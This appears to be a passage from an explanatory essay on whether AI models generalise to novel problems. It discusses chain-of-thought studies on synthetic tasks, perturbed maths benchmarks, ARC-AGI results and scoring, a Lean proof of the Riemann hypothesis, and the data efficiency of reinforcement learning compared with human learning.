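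Two months later, Sutskever used two students to illustrate his complaint that models generalise much worse than people. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career and thinks models resemble the first.

### Small models trained from scratch

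Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so it's hard to tell which problems are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models on an artificial task. They were testing chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

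The task has two operations on short strings of letters. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "move" takes the first letter to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, which allows four combinations. For "move, move", LAMP becomes AMPL and then MPLA.

The models were always right on combinations they had seen in training. When they were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, "move, move", they always got the first step right but reached the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases. Models trained only on "replace, move" and tested on "move, replace" always wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer. They carried out the operations in the order they had learned, and the order doesn't affect the result.

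Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning of this kind is a "brittle mirage" that depends on patterns from the training data. The failures are real, but the training data made them likely. In the three training combinations, "move" as a first step was always followed by "replace". A model could therefore ignore the second instruction whenever the first was "move" and apply "replace" anyway, which would turn AMPL into NZCY instead of MPLA. Models trained on a single combination could fit their data without using the instructions at all. The five even strings pose the same problem, because they also fit several rules.

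More varied training can greatly improve performance, as it did for Kang and colleagues' video models. Zhao and colleagues' models quickly learned a combination missing from their original training data when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training.

The length tests have a similar limitation. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Some transformers learn a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, and training on only four-letter strings never changes the list for a fifth position. Marcus's network failed on its last bit for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, whose transformers generalised well to longer sums only after the researchers built the structure of addition into the position labels, so that the network could match digits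 of the same place value.

Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the task requires only computation. Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another, but the letter task gives them no reason to. He also objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small, and that the study has no human comparison. The objection about size is now much weaker, because Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models of up to 3 billion weights, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion after fine-tuning. His first objection is stronger, because a model that can check its work and start again may recover from the kind of mistake that caused the failures here.

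The study's theorem adds little. It measures the distance between the training and test distributions as

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of items A,

and says that the test loss is at most the training loss plus 2B times this distance, plus a small term for chance, where B is the largest possible loss. For problems that the training source never produces, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which no loss can reach anyway. The theorem is therefore compatible with perfect answers on such problems. It also holds only for a function chosen before seeing the data. For a trained network, it would need something like the description length in the compression bound.

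### School problems with changed numbers

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested commercial and open models on their benchmark GSM-Symbolic, which turns problems from GSM8K into templates. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) explains that a program then fills in each template to make many variants that need the same reasoning.

The models of that time usually did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals. They did much worse, by up to 65%, when a problem included an extra clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

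The evidence from changing the numbers in problems now looks weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison with different prompts and accounted for how much arithmetic each variant requires. For five models, the difference between originals and variants disappeared under every prompt. The study covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights and leaves out recent ones, so it revises earlier findings about older models but doesn't show how current models perform.

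Adding a distracting clause is a better test than changing the numbers, because new numbers leave the familiar solution intact. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added controls to this test. It compared problems containing a misleading clause with problems containing a harmless clause of the same length with the same digits, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the model interprets the clause. In a separate check, harmless padding lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so extra text alone has little effect.

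### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC tests so that familiarity with earlier problems would not help. In the first two versions, each task has a different rule for turning one small coloured grid into another. The solver has to work out the rule from a few example pairs and apply it to a new grid.

After training on the public practice tasks, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI in late 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25%.

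ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 simple games. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to experiment. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all the games, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37%.

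The low scores came partly from failures to understand the games, as well as from the penalty for slow play. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often noticed what a single action did but didn't use such observations to work out how the game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. These errors closely match what Chollet's account predicted.

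The scores then rose within months. The table gives some of the results that ARC Prize lists.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

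The scores for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 depend on an adapted test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it saves in the standard setup, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

This doesn't make the higher score unfair, because the adapter contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer and rejects only software made for the benchmark. Such software can produce very misleading scores. With a hand-built strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the strategy's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

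GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In games of this kind, deep learning models can now put together new programs at the time of use to adapt to substantially novel situations, which Chollet's textbook says they can't do.

It is harder to say how novel the games were, because companies could study the format and practise on similar puzzles once the benchmark was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.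 These results would be expected if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, although the test can't show what Anthropic trained it on. The test was done before GPT-6 came out.

A model can do well on new problems if it has trained on similar ones. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on nothing but ARC tasks, solved about 76% of the public test tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The rules in those tasks were new to the model but evidently of a familiar kind. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small shows a similar gap later in the benchmark series, with near-perfect scores on the simplest grids and scores near zero in the games.

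### A proof that no training set contained

Famous open problems avoid this difficulty because they have no existing solution to memorise. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Whether it is true determines how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows the best simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude over about six weeks.

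The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the checkers confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorem is the original hypothesis, and that the proof uses no unproven assumptions. Several independent programs gave the same result.

Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's own account of the work. Alpöge says he had the plan of combining two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of further steps that astonished him, and "far outpaced" him near the end. By his account, a person chose the direction, but much of the new mathematics came from the model.

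A sceptic could still call the Riemann proof a recombination of known ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thought that description partly fit an earlier result, OpenAI's proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which used many ideas that people had toyed with but not combined. His first impression of the Riemann proof, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, was that its ideas are completely different. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still working out which of these the proof contains.

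By the definitions at the start of this section, the proof is a new, very long combination under old rules. Lean's rules of inference are fixed, and each line applies one that appeared many times in the model's training data. Finding the proof was still difficult, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length and almost none of them prove the theorem. But if this proof counts as "recombination", so does nearly everything mathematicians do, and the term can't define the limit of what these systems can learn.

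### Which part supplies the novelty

Neither result comes from learning a distribution of human text alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pretraining is the next-token training described earlier. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a reward r that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces the attempt y, the simplest version changes the weights in the direction

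E[r(y) × ∇ log p(y)],

where E is the average over the model's own attempts. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is next-token training on the model's own correct attempts. The algorithm is still gradient descent, but nobody collected the data. The model and the checker produce them together, and the distribution changes as the model improves.

This allows a model to surpass the people whose text it learned from, but only if some of its attempts succeed. If they all fail, r is always 0 and the weights don't change. For a hidden parity of ten bits out of 100, a model that guesses sets of positions at random would need trillions of attempts before it got its first reward.

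Checking also helps after training. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model proposes the right next step 1% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting all 100 right in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. With a checker that recognises a right step, the model can try each step up to 1,000 times, and its chance of finishing is 99.6%. Real checkers help less than this, because Lean confirms that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the goal. Search and checking can therefore turn a rare good idea into a proof only if the model gives that idea a high enough probability. If it gave a crucial step a probability of 10⁻²⁰, no feasible number of attempts would find it.

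The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough comparison between the effects of training and of reasoning at the time of use. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored over 98% at both. Its weights were the same in every run, so the gains came from longer reasoning and a better memory for that reasoning. OpenAI saw a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between steps. But under comparable settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38% while GPT-6 Astra reached nearly 100%, so training matters at least as much as reasoning at the time of use.

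While GPT-6 Astra plays, its weights stay fixed, as Chollet's textbook says they must. It keeps what it learns about a particular game in the text it writes. Each move is also an experiment that shows what an action causes, not just which events tend to occur together. Training has given the model a procedure for learning new games, which in Chollet's terms is some ability to acquire skills. TabPFN similarly learned a procedure for making predictions from new tables.

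It is uncertain how widely that ability extends. Reinforcement learning gets a clear signal from games, which report progress, and from Lean, which checks proofs. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For most tasks like wedding planning, no program can check whether an attempt was right.

### How much data people need

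ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra already meets this standard if efficiency is measured by the number of actions it takes in a new game, but current methods are far from meeting it if efficiency is measured by the amount of data needed to build such a model. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that a model needs more than 100,000 times as many words as a child, not counting the attempts it makes in reinforcement learning.

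Counting only words somewhat understates how much data children learn from, because they also see, touch and act. This extra data can't be the main reason children need fewer words than language models, since blind children learn to speak fluently with much less sensory data. Evolution may account for more. It has shaped how animals see and move over hundreds of millions of years, and a person who learns a new game in a few tries draws on that as well as on a lifetime of handling objects. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement but doubts that it explains why people learn mathematics and programming so quickly, since these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

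Built-in assumptions can replace data for networks too. Cognizant's small model trained for about four hours on a single processor and used no text from the internet. Its designers had built the grids' two-dimensional layout into it and added training examples made by altering the original ones. These assumptions are useful for little besides coloured grids, whereas a child's seem to help with almost everything people learn.

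Companies can make up for inefficient learning in games, mathematics and programming by generating practice problems, since computers can run and check millions of attempts. Chollet's rocket is a harder case. A simulator could supply the launches, but only because engineers already know the laws of motion. Where nobody knows the rules well enough to write a simulator, as with the effects of a new drug on patients, every attempt takes time and money, so a learner that needs a great many attempts is of little use.
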